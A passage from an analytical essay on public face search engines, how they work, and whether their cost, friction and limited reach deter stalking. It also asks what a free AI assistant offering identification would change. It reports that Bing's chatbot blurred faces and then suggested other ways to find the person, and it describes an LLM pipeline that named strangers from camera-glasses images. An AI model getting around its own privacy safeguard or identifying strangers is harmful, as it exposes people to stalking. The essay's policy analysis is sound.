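# Friction, cost and reach as protections against face identification abuse

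## How face search works and what limits its use

A face search engine takes a photograph of a face and returns other pictures of the same face from around the web, with links to the pages where they appear. Several are open to the public. Silverman (2025), in *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, surveyed nine that run in an ordinary web browser and noted that many professional investigators now rely on such tools. The companies behind them tend to advertise them as a way for people to find out where their own pictures appear online. But the technology doesn't limit users to searching for their own faces, and the same few clicks can help identify a stranger.

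Early in 2016 Egor Tsvetkov, a 21-year-old photographer, photographed people sitting opposite him on the St Petersburg metro without asking them. He ran the pictures through FindFace, a service that a Moscow company had launched that February, supposedly to help with online dating. FindFace compared each face with the public photos on VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network. *The Russian Art of Meta-Stalking* (Global Voices, 2016) reports that, by Tsvetkov's own count, it found the profiles of 70 percent of the young passengers and did about half as well with older ones.

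Tsvetkov had an easier problem than today's face search engines, which search the open web. He searched a single social network, where every hit was somebody's profile.

### From a photograph to a list of pages

The British Upper Tribunal's judgment in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) gives an unusually full public description of a face search engine. Clearview AI is an American company that sells face search to police and security agencies. The judgment reproduces a lower tribunal's findings on how the system works, which were based on evidence from Clearview's general counsel.

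Before anyone searches, programs called crawlers visit public web pages and copy the images, along with each page's address, any caption and, for pictures from social media, the name on the profile. Software then discards images without faces. The crawlers do not get past passwords, so images in a locked account are not collected from it. By October 2022, Clearview held more than 20 billion images and was adding an estimated 75 million a day.

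Next, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, which engineers call an embedding or a vector. Clearview's lists are 512 numbers long, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Nobody assigns the numbers meanings such as the width of the nose or the gap between the eyes. Engineers train the network on many pictures until it produces similar lists for two photos of the same person, even if the light, angle or haircut has changed, and very different lists for photos of different people. The lists work only with the network that produced them, so, as the Upper Tribunal records, nobody could use Clearview's vectors in a phone or another company's system.

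Clearview stores the lists so that similar faces sit near each other, which makes searching billions of them practical. When a user uploads a new photo, the same network converts it into a list too, and the system looks for its nearest neighbours. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, write the whole operation in one line:

$$\mathrm{SEARCH}(x^q; F, D) = \mathrm{Top}_K\big[\mathrm{SIM}(F(x^q), F(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

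Here $x^q$ is the uploaded photo, $D$ the database, $\tilde{x}$ each picture in it, and $F$ the network that makes the lists. $\mathrm{Top}_K$ keeps the $K$ best matches. $\mathrm{SIM}$ is the cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{SIM}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A smaller angle means the faces are more similar.

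A list of the best $K$ matches always contains something, even when the database has no picture of the person. Clearview therefore sets a similarity threshold and returns nothing if the best match falls below it. Otherwise it shows up to 120 small pictures in order of similarity, each with a green or amber circle and a link to its source. It gives no percentage and does not declare that two photos show the same person, so the client has to judge. Users of the public engines have to do the same. When Michigan Public (2023) showed sample results from PimEyes, one of the best-known of these services, some of the hits were other people.

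PimEyes' home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, is not much help in judging how well the matching works, because it advertises 99.5 percent accuracy in one place and 98 percent in another. A better indication comes from a 2020 test that the journalists Laufer and Meineck describe in *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*. They took screenshots of 94 members of the German parliament from its television channel, many of them at an angle, and shrank the heads to the size of stamps. PimEyes found further photos of 93 of them in under five minutes. Politicians are among the most photographed people, however. A banker whom the journalists call Dylan got only two results, although one was a party snapshot from eight years earlier that he had forgotten.

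The matching software is easy to get. Wang and colleagues tested ten networks that anyone can download, using pictures of 20 celebrities mixed into a database of about 41,000 images. For a celebrity with 90 pictures in the database, for example, they took the 90 closest matches and counted how many showed that person. The weakest network got 49 percent right and the strongest 97 percent. A database of billions contains far more lookalikes, so those scores would not hold on the open web. Still, a would-be competitor mostly lacks the enormous collection of faces and links, which will also matter in considering what an AI assistant could do.

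### From a page to a name

A face search gives the user a set of web pages. Laufer and Meineck point out that PimEyes does not supply the person's name, though in many cases the pages do. Bellingcat, an investigative group that publishes a guide to such tools, likewise says that the linked websites often allow identification. ABC 17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* describes a reporter's trial on consenting colleagues, in which getting from face to name took "a click or two" in multiple cases.

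The amount of work left for the user depends on the search results. A staff page or a captioned news photo identifies the person immediately, but a face in the background of someone else's concert picture may not identify them at all. The user may have to open several pages, discard the lookalikes and notice that two of the remaining pages point to the same person.

European law restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, but PimEyes' founders told Laufer and Meineck that a service which assigns no names to faces raises no legal issue. Whether or not that argument would succeed in court, it makes little difference to the person in the photograph. The distinction between matching a face and naming a person is also less clear than it sounds. Clearview told the Canadian regulators that it held no information about names associated with its images, yet the Upper Tribunal lists the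 names of social media profiles among the data its crawlers copy.

Software can now do the remaining work too. *Dox Glasses* (Tatter, Vaitkus and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a young man approached Kashif Hoda, who was boarding a train at Harvard Square in 2024, said he recognised him and mentioned his work. A month later, Hoda learned from a viral video that the man was one of two Harvard students who had connected camera glasses to a face search engine. *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024), the students' own description of the project, explains that the engine returned web addresses, a program collected the text of those pages, and a large language model (the kind of system behind AI chatbots) worked out the person's name and occupation from it. The students credit the language model with making the process fully automatic. They have published no accuracy figures, so the project shows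 that the last step can be automated but gives little indication of how often that would succeed.

### Three technologies that resemble face search

Face search is easy to confuse with ordinary reverse image search, because both start from an uploaded picture and PimEyes uses both terms for its own product. Ordinary reverse image search works on the picture as a whole. TinEye, a long-running service of this type, computes a compact fingerprint of the image and compares it with the fingerprints in its index. It can find cropped, resized or recoloured copies, but TinEye states that it cannot find different images of the same person. It therefore can't identify the stranger on the train from a photo taken a minute ago, because that photo has no copies online. Only a system that recognises the same face in different pictures can connect that photo with one from a wedding in 2015.

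A phone uses face verification when it unlocks for its owner. Like face search, verification compares measurements of faces, but it makes only one comparison, between the face in front of the camera and one the owner enrolled earlier. The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, distinguishes verification from identification. Identification establishes who somebody is by comparing them with people stored in a database, while verification is "one-to-one". Verification can't reveal a stranger's name because it needs a claimed identity to begin with.

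Some face search systems are closed to the public. Clearview's clients are public and private bodies working in national security or criminal law enforcement, according to the Upper Tribunal, so Wang and colleagues are wrong to group it with PimEyes as a service that lets anyone upload a photo. The company was less strict in its early days, when, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found, private businesses gained access through free trials. Restricting who can search does not settle whether the database is lawful. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and its power to do so is still in dispute. The company has permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

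An ordinary person with a grudge or a crush, though, can use PimEyes but not Clearview, whose customer check shuts such people out. The argument about public face search concerns a weaker kind of protection, a barrier, which keeps some people from using a tool without making its use impossible.

### Cost, friction and reach

Cost is the money a user must pay before getting a usable result. When Laufer and Meineck examined PimEyes in 2020, a search was free and showed small previews with the name of the website, but links to the images required a subscription of 16 to 23 euros a month. A user therefore had to pay only if the preview and the website's name were not enough.

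Friction is the time, steps and effort it takes to get a result, excluding money. To search for a face, the user has to go to a separate website, upload the picture, tick a box or two, sort through the faces and read the pages they came from. The Harvard students' glasses removed nearly all of this work.

Reach is the number of people who know that a tool exists and have it at hand when they want it. Someone who read about face search last year may not think of it, or may not remember the site's name, when they become curious about a stranger on a train. Three years after its founding, PimEyes told Laufer and Meineck that it had only about 350 premium subscribers. That figure leaves out everyone who searched without paying, but it doesn't suggest that the site was widely known.

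Each of these barriers can change without the others. In 2020 PimEyes was little known and free to try. It is now famous, with quotations from the BBC, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* on its home page, but the *Times* quotation gives the price as $29.99 a month, which is expensive for anybody acting on a whim. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported that the students did not release their code, so the glasses had almost no reach even though they had almost no friction. Removing one barrier may therefore change very little while another remains. For example, a lower price does nothing for people who have never heard of the service, and a viral video may do little for people who give up at the payment page.

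### The claim, in two parts

If a new tool made all of this easier, the right measure of its effect would be marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could and would already do with existing tools. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 people a month used a new assistant to track down somebody who did not want to be found, and that 900 of them would otherwise have paid for a face search engine and succeeded. The marginal risk comes from the other 100, plus any extra harm the 900 do because searching has become so easy. The new tool adds risk even though nearly all of the 1,000 could have used an existing engine, because not all of them would have.

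The worry about free assistants is often expressed as a single thought, but it contains two propositions:

1. The cost, friction and limited reach of today's face search engines hold misuse down.
2. A free mass-market assistant that identified faces would remove those barriers.

The first claim is that a subscription fee or an unfamiliar website deters people who would misuse face search. Evidence about their behaviour can support or undermine this claim. If it is false, a free assistant could remove these barriers and misuse would hardly change.

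The second claim is about a product, and it can be false even if the first is true. An assistant that can look at a photo and read web pages has no collection of billions of faces to search, so its maker would have to build or rent one. Renting is possible in principle, since PimEyes was already selling searches to other companies' software in 2020, for about a euro each and less than a cent at very large volumes. But the maker might decline to do either, or might build the feature and have the assistant refuse to name private individuals. It might also charge a subscription, which would restore the cost, or tie each search to an account that investigators could trace, which would add a deterrent that today's engines may lack. In any of these cases, the small barriers could matter as much as their defenders believe, and the assistant would still leave some of them in place.

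## The case that small barriers protect people

American lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that information has when it is public but hard to find or to connect to a person. The Supreme Court made it a legal standard in 1989, long before the public could search for a face, in *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, a dispute over criminal records.

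### The Medico brothers' records

In 1978 Robert Schakne, a CBS reporter, and the Reporters Committee, a group that defends press freedom, asked the FBI for its rap sheets on four brothers, William, Phillip, Samuel and Charles Medico. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. According to *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), a retrospective in the Reporters Committee's own magazine, The News Media & The Law, they wanted the sheets because the brothers ran a company that Pennsylvania investigators linked to organised crime and suspected of winning defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released William's sheet because he was dead, and Phillip's and Samuel's when they died during the litigation. It would not release the sheet of Charles, the last living brother.

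The journalists relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. An appeals court refused to apply the privacy exemption, partly because the entries on a rap sheet are public at some point in a local courthouse or police station. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. According to the Department of Justice's guide for federal agencies, *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the Court treated a rap sheet as a compilation of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information" and pointed out that nobody would need the Act to get the items if they really were freely available.

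Without the FBI's file, someone curious about Charles Medico would have had to guess which counties he had been in trouble in, visit each courthouse and sheriff's office, and combine the results. The file contained no secret facts, but it replaced all that work with one request. The FBI and other agencies had already compiled rap sheets on some 24 million people, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia.

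A face search engine similarly adds only the connection between photographs that were already public, such as a wedding picture, a staff page and a party snapshot. The ruling doesn't bind such a company, because it concerns what a federal agency must hand over. The Court also relied on a second ground, that the Act exists to show what the government is doing and one citizen's rap sheet shows very little of that. The Court was deciding whether Charles Medico had an interest in staying obscure, so it didn't need to ask how many people would have looked him up if they could.

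### Cost as an unwritten rule

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) turned the Court's intuition into a general theory. He starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that four things restrain behaviour: law, markets, social norms and what Surden calls structure, the physical and technical state of the world. All four work by making some actions harder, riskier or more expensive.

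Some structural constraints are deliberate, such as a fence or encryption. Others, which Surden calls latent, were not designed and exist only because something happens to be difficult. His main example is a court file that contains somebody's social security number. When files were on paper, finding the number meant going to the records office, asking a clerk for the boxes and reading through perhaps thousands of pages. No law had to forbid people from collecting such numbers on a large scale, because hardly anyone would take the trouble.

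Surden then borrows the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition of a legal right: a person has one when others have a duty to refrain from doing something to them. Surden argues that if difficulty makes others refrain just as reliably, the person has something that works like a right, even though no statute mentions it. He calls this a structural right. When a new technology removes the difficulty, the person loses that right, much as if a legislature had repealed a privacy law, but without a vote. Surden calls this loss a rights-shift. One occurred with the court files when courts put searchable documents on public websites.

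This unwritten protection is stronger than a law in one respect, because it hinders everyone who tries, whether or not anyone would catch them. A law deters through the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught and convicted multiplied by the punishment. Somebody who looks up a stranger's face at home is unlikely to get caught because the stranger will probably not find out. But a practical barrier lasts only as long as the technological limits that create it. In 2007 Surden could write that expense alone kept people from secretly sequencing a neighbour's DNA to learn about their health, and sequencing has become vastly cheaper since.

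Surden's theory doesn't fit face search neatly. He describes structural constraints as nearly all-or-nothing, so that the behaviour hardly happens until the barrier is removed and people are free to do it. That fairly describes the barrier created by thousands of pages of paper. A monthly subscription and a few minutes on an unfamiliar website are a much smaller obstacle, and plenty of people get past it.

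### Obscurity as a matter of degree

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, has spent much of his career on the territory between secret and public. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, define information as obscure online if it lacks at least one of four things that a stranger needs in order to find or understand it. IAPP's *Making the case for online obscurity and less anonymity*, a report of a talk by Hartzog from an association of privacy professionals, gives everyday examples of each:

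- **Search visibility.** A page is more obscure if Google and other search engines don't index it.
- **Unprotected access.** Privacy settings or encryption keep outsiders from opening it.
- **Identification.** A pseudonym or a variant of a name hides whom it concerns.
- **Clarity.** Friends will understand a cryptic post that means nothing to anyone else.

If a friend posts a concert photo on an open web page with the caption "best night ever" and no names, anyone can open the page, but searching for the people in the photo by name won't find it, and a stranger who comes across it won't know who they are. Face search makes the photo visible to anyone who has another picture of one of those faces. If the results also include a captioned staff photo, the caption identifies the person, and the name and employer help a stranger make sense of the other results. Access control is the only one of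 the four factors that face search doesn't affect, because the crawlers stop at passwords.

Hartzog and Stutzman anticipated this problem. They ask whether a website that adds face recognition search has broken a promise to users who uploaded photos before the site allowed it. Those users may never have thought about such searches, but they chose what to upload when nobody could use a face to find their photos.

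Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, define obscurity in economic terms, as the transaction costs of finding or understanding information. They argue that most people who worry about government surveillance want it to be "hard but possible" rather than impossible, and that the remedies these people favour, such as warrants and strong encryption, all add friction. They also note that faces are a special case, because it is impractical to hide one's face in public or to change it.

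### The price of following somebody

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to quantify how much cheaper an intrusion has to become before a protection is gone. They started from *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits what the government may do without a warrant. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device. Five justices, in separate opinions, thought that such long tracking invaded privacy in itself.

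Justice Alito, writing for four justices, observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation. He gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani estimated the costs, starting with an FBI agent's pay and benefits of about $131,000 a year, or $50 an hour. They left out the price of equipment, which an agency spreads over many cases, and the cost of analysing the results.

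| Method | Cost per hour over 1 day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five agents on foot, covert | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, covert | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper on the car | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| Device that imitates a phone mast | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
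| GPS tracker on the car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Tracking someone costs far less once agents no longer have to follow in person. A beeper only shows agents which way to drive, so two of them still have to sit in a car around the clock. With GPS, two agents each spend an hour installing the tracker and an hour removing it, and the service fee is about $40 for the month. Covert pursuit with five cars costs about 770 times as much as GPS tracking.

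Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb from these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the law should step in. They admit that the factor of ten is "somewhat arbitrary", but it matches the Court's decisions. Tracking with a beeper costs a little less than half as much per hour as using five cars, and the Court accepted beepers on public roads in 1983. GPS costs less than a tenth as much per hour as a beeper, even on the first day.

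They also calculate how cheaper tracking increased the number of people the FBI could follow. After *Jones*, the FBI said it had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many people covertly with teams of five would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the Bureau had. Legislators had never needed to cap the number of people under constant watch, because the number of agents already limited it.

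A rule based on ratios works oddly for face search, because a drop from one cent to nothing counts as infinitely large. Most of the dollars in the table are wages, so a sensible correction is to price the user's time as well. Suppose a search today requires a $30 subscription and half an hour of sifting, and the user's time is worth $20 an hour. The search then costs $40. With a free assistant that takes half a minute, it would cost about 17 cents, far less than a tenth as much. These are rough guesses, but no plausible change to them would bring the ratio near ten. The ratio does not show how many more people would search.

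### From cheap searches to more misuse

To get from falling costs to rising harm, the defenders of small barriers need a claim about people. None of these works sets it out formally, but put together they support an argument like this:

1. Most potential misuse of face search is weakly motivated.
2. Weak motives yield to small costs.
3. Removing the costs therefore releases misuse out of proportion to their size.

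There is reason to think that weak motives are more common than strong ones. Hartzog and Stutzman cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimates that a person can truly know about 150 people and recognise about 2,000, which leaves everyone else a stranger. Most people have a lasting grievance against very few others, if any, but they pass strangers every day who attract, annoy or intrigue them. These impulses are very common, and a person who would misuse a tool because of one is an opportunist.

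The effect of costs on such people is easier to see with a little algebra. Let $N$ be the number of people who in some year feel an urge to misuse face search, $r$ the share of them within a tool's reach, $v$ what the result is worth to each of them, and $c$ its cost in money and effort. The number who go ahead is roughly

$$M = N \cdot r \cdot P(v > c)$$

where $P(v > c)$ is the share who want the result enough to bear the cost. Take some invented numbers. A million people feel the urge, 2 percent know of a tool, and 1 percent want the answer badly enough to pay today's price. Then 200 people go ahead. If the tool becomes free and effortless and half of the million would now use it, but no more of them have heard of it, the number is 10,000. If instead the price stays and 60 percent come to know of it, it is 6,000. With both changes it is 300,000. The barriers multiply each other, which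 is why a tool that removed all of them at once would worry people more than a price cut at an existing engine.

That calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that people who want the tool are no more likely than others to know about it. Someone with a strong motive will look for it and find it. If all 10,000 strongly motivated people already know of the tool, misuse rises from 10,000 to 304,000, a thirtyfold increase instead of a 1,500-fold one. If there were also only 5,000 opportunists, instead of the 490,000 in the example, it would rise from 10,000 to just 13,000. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how many opportunists there are. The calculation also counts searches, not harm, and an opportunist's search may well do less harm than a stalker's.

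The claim that *small* barriers deter weakly motivated people depends the most on evidence from other fields. Stanford CIS (2013), an essay on obscurity from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, says that "less committed folks, however, experience great effort as a deterrent". Surden's paper files and Alito's surveillance teams also required great effort. To argue that $30 and a few minutes have a similar effect, defenders must draw on work such as research on whether people still attempt suicide when a common method becomes harder to access.

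### The companies that held face search back

Google was among the companies best placed to offer everyone a free face search, and it decided not to. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then its executive chairman, told a technology conference that Google had built such a tool and withheld it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. He thought people could use it very badly as well as for good.

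In *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill describes a 2017 demonstration in which a Facebook engineer wore a baseball cap with a phone strapped to it, and the phone spoke the name of a person he looked at. Facebook didn't release that either. According to Hill, both companies could put names to strangers' faces years before Clearview became known, but considered it too dangerous to offer to the public. Smaller companies with less to lose released similar tools.

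Google and Facebook already had a huge audience and far more photos than a newcomer would, and Facebook also had names to go with them. Their restraint therefore suggests that people who understood the product thought it dangerous to make it widely available. It is weaker evidence that small barriers protect people, because in 2011 Google was choosing between face search for everyone and almost none at all, not between a free tool and one that cost $30 a month. The companies also faced legal risk. An Illinois law requires consent before a business collects measurements of a face, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law over a much milder feature, which suggested whom to tag in a photo.

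### Whether public information can be private

One objection is that photos on open web pages are already public, so there is no privacy to protect. Courts have often reasoned this way. Hartzog and Selinger cite a 1967 Supreme Court opinion that denied constitutional protection to what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", and the 1983 beeper decision, which held that a driver on public roads can't expect his movements to be private. Utah's Judicial Council faced the same question in 2004, when it was considering whether to put court records online. The News Media & The Law reports that the council considered the public status of individual records the most compelling argument against protecting compilations of them.

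Defenders of small barriers reply that "public" covers very different situations. A few hundred people may have seen a face at a concert, and a few dozen may have looked at the photo afterwards, but that exposes the person far less than letting any stranger with a phone retrieve the photo on demand. The Supreme Court accepted a distinction of this kind for the Medico file, and five justices accepted one for the 28 days of driving, although anybody on the road could have seen the car. Surden adds that legislators don't forbid what nobody can practically do, so the lack of a law doesn't mean they decided to leave people exposed.

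This seems right but incomplete. A person does lose something when scattered traces become a profile. But obscurity also protects people whom the public has good reason to examine. The journalists who lost in 1989 still argue that arrests which lead to no prosecution reveal a good deal about how officials use their power. In a later case, a federal appeals court let the government withhold documents from a man who had obtained them under the same Act years earlier, because they were no longer freely available. Surden concedes more generally that a barrier stops harmless and useful searches along with harmful ones. Utah's council praised practical obscurity but still recommended putting the records online.

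### Whether a barrier that money can defeat is worth having

A paywall can still be useful even though anyone with a credit card can get past it, just as a garden fence can be useful even though a fit adult can climb it. Defenders of such barriers accept that some people will get past them. Stanford CIS, for example, grants that competent and determined searchers will always find a way.

Another Stanford CIS essay makes the point with a California law that lets minors delete things they have posted online. Critics called the law pointless because it doesn't cover copies that other people have reposted, so posts that have gone viral stay online. The essay argues that the law still makes a good deal of embarrassing material harder to find, and that the critics are wrong to treat all personal information as if it were as dangerous as a nude selfie.

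Small barriers work best against harms that grow with the number of people who search, such as idle messages from strangers, mockery, and the feeling that anyone on the train might know one's name. A barrier that stops nine searchers in ten prevents most of that. The defence is weakest against harms that take only one searcher. If a violent former partner is willing to pay, the woman who moved to get away from him is no safer because thousands of curious strangers gave up at the payment page.

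## The case that the barriers stop few who mean harm

People who doubt that small barriers matter can point to that former partner. He has been able to use face search for years, and $30 is trivial to someone who has been angry for months. If most serious harm comes from people like him, an assistant that refuses to name faces prevents very little of it and withholds the feature from everyone who would have used it well.

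### The user and the tool

Giorgi Gobronidze, a security scholar from Georgia, bought PimEyes around the end of 2021. In a 2022 interview, *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, the German news site netzpolitik.org asked him whether it was a tool for stalkers. He answered, "If I am stalking someone I will do it with or without PimEyes." He compared the company to a gunmaker, who he said is not guilty of a murder someone else commits. In The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022), he said, "We're just a tool provider."

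His answer combines a claim about blame with a prediction. He could be right about blame and still be wrong about how much stalking there would be without PimEyes, because a stalker can be fully responsible for something he could not have done without help. Only the prediction bears on marginal risk. It amounts to a claim of complete displacement, meaning that if one tool were unavailable, the same people would do the same harm with another.

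Gobronidze also thought that closing PimEyes would achieve little, because others could build the same thing and there would "still be copies out there". Meta came close to this argument in February 2026, after the *New York Times* reported its plans for NameTag, a feature that would let its camera glasses name people. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, the company replied that it was still thinking through its options and that "some products already exist in the market". This suggests, though Meta didn't say so, that one more product would change little.

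### Added risk in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) offer a six-step method for testing this kind of argument. They used it to examine how much AI models that anyone can download add to the harm people could already do with closed models or a web search. Kevin Bankston, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the study of surveillance costs with the factor-of-ten rule. The six steps carry over fairly easily to face identification.

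An analyst begins by identifying the threat, including who the culprits are and what resources they have. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump different threats together, and the phrase "misuse of face search" does the same. It covers both a determined abuser with a lasting motive against a particular person and an opportunist who wants the name of a stranger on a train. It may also cover organised groups. In a letter to Gobronidze, the US senator Blackburn (2025) cited press reports that activists had used PimEyes to identify at least 20 immigration officers. People disagree about whether that was abuse or accountability, but a subscription fee didn't stop it. The case that barriers stop few who mean harm is strong for determined abusers and organised groups, and much weaker for opportunists.

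PimEyes reported about 118,000 searches a day in 2023 and a database of nearly three billion faces, according to Makologics' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces*. A year earlier, Gobronidze had put the database at 2.1 billion at most. In 2025 he announced a search through billions of online videos, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes' new tool will be able to search billions of faces*. People unwilling to subscribe could still use PimEyes through bots on a messaging app, netzpolitik.org found, and at least one of these bots served mostly men trying to find and stalk women. This favours the opposing view, since the capability already exists and is growing without an assistant. But the search count doesn't show how many people were looking for themselves and how many for someone else.

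The third step covers existing defences, and those at PimEyes are weak. Users tick a box to confirm that the face is their own. The company can give billing details to the police, and it watches for odd patterns, such as one man uploading pictures of ten different women in a day. An interviewer suggested to Gobronidze that a less obvious stalker would go unnoticed, and he said only that the company might notice, for example if the target was a child. He also said that looking up a neighbour was "not a problem".

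People can also ask to be removed from the results. A law professor quoted by Universiteit Leiden (2024) explains that Europeans have a right to have specific photos removed, and that the search engine must comply within a month. But opting out didn't work well for Cher Scarlett, an American computer engineer. PimEyes had found explicit pictures of her from 2005, and in April 2022 it confirmed that she had opted out. When The New York Times searched for her face a month later, with her permission, it got more than 100 results, including the explicit ones. Gobronidze explained that an opt-out removes only photos very similar to the one submitted, so people have to keep repeating it.

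Weak defences support the opposing view, because one company's refusal protects people less when another company will answer. But they don't show that a new tool would be harmless, since a free assistant would also lack a payment record, the safeguard Gobronidze emphasised most.

The fourth step requires evidence of added risk, and that evidence is missing. Ideally, it would compare how much misuse similar people commit with and without a free tool. Gobronidze and Meta offered no such comparison. The same gap exists beyond face identification. Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they examined, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of downloadable models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools.

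However, two cases that Kapoor and colleagues examine offer a helpful precedent. The first is the automated search for security flaws in software, where they judge that open models add little risk because attackers have had good automated tools for years. The second is fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, and a single bot using older software had already produced more than 100,000 of them. Kapoor and colleagues still conclude that open models add considerable risk, partly because they can be adapted to depict a specific person and partly because they make the job much easier for non-experts.

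So under this method, a company cannot excuse itself merely by showing that a harm was already possible, because ease of use also counts. For a determined abuser, face search looks like the software case, because he already has a tool that works. For an opportunist, it looks more like the fake-image case, but with a difference that favours the opposing view. Making a convincing fake in Photoshop takes skill, whereas PimEyes requires an upload, a ticked box and a payment, so an assistant would remove a smaller obstacle than the image models did.

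The fifth step is to judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. The maker of an assistant has more control than the maker of a downloadable model, since it can log, limit or refuse requests, or withdraw the feature. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify people in internal tests. Skeptics accept that refusal is feasible but doubt that it achieves anything. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot blurred faces for privacy and then suggested other ways to find the person, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. Google's chatbot Bard refused to discuss pictures of people at all, while Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, correctly named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. These examples show gaps in the refusals, but they don't show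 that other tools can fully replace an assistant that refuses. TinEye, one of Bing's suggestions, can't match two different photos of the same face, and the person Google Lens named is famous.

The opposing view assumes that today's engines will stay open and that determined abusers do most of the harm. A regulator who managed to close the engines would weaken this view, though its defenders can cite Gobronidze's prediction of endless copies. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release something, because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

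### What blind users lost in 2023

The benefit people mention most is help for the blind. In March 2023, Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind users with sighted volunteers, began testing Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photos that users took. By September, the trial had grown from nearly 200 testers to 16,000, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. Jonathan Mosen, a blind businessman in New Zealand, used Be My AI to tell the shampoo from the conditioner in a hotel bathroom, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*.

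By July, Be My Eyes had stopped telling Mosen anything about faces, saying it had obscured them for privacy reasons. Mosen felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. OpenAI worried about face recognition and about the model misjudging people's gender or emotions. David Redmond, writing for Vision Ireland, described extreme upset and heated arguments in Facebook groups, where some users blamed Be My Eyes.

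The model had never been able to name many people, so it would be misleading to treat this as a ban on identification. An OpenAI researcher said that it recognised mainly public figures, including Altman but not the company's other employees. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) stated that users wanted to hear what a relative looked like in a family photo, or check their own appearance, and were not asking for identification. A week after that statement, OpenAI announced that it was working on letting the app describe faces without naming anyone. The company hoped "someday" to let blind people identify others as sighted people do.

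Descriptions of people did come back. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), an interview study of Be My AI users, records descriptions of people's hair, age, gender and ethnicity. One woman was pleased to learn from a picture that her friend was East Asian. Eight participants had run into mistakes or tactless wording, such as "an old woman" for someone with grey hair. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how some blind people now use the app to learn about their own appearance. The largest loss of 2023 could therefore have been avoided without naming anybody.

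A narrower loss remains for blind people, who might reasonably want a phone to recognise their friends across a room, as sighted people can. Sighted people don't recognise strangers, so to match their ability an assistant needs only a small set of faces that the user already knows, perhaps with each friend's consent, rather than an index of the whole web. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) notes that names on social media help blind users mostly when they know the people concerned, and describes a company that introduced recognition only for users who opted in. Even with consent, blind users may feel that they are pressing their friends to agree.

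Accessibility can also serve as an advertisement. According to MacRumors, Meta originally planned to offer NameTag first to people attending a conference for the blind, but didn't. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026), which announces a partnership with a Canadian charity, lists reading text, identifying objects and describing surroundings, none of which requires naming anyone. Disabled people also have their own reasons to fear being watched. Mother Jones' *Is Meta using disabled people to promote its glasses?* (2026) points out that insurers have long used private investigators to follow disability claimants.

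### Checking a suspected fraudster

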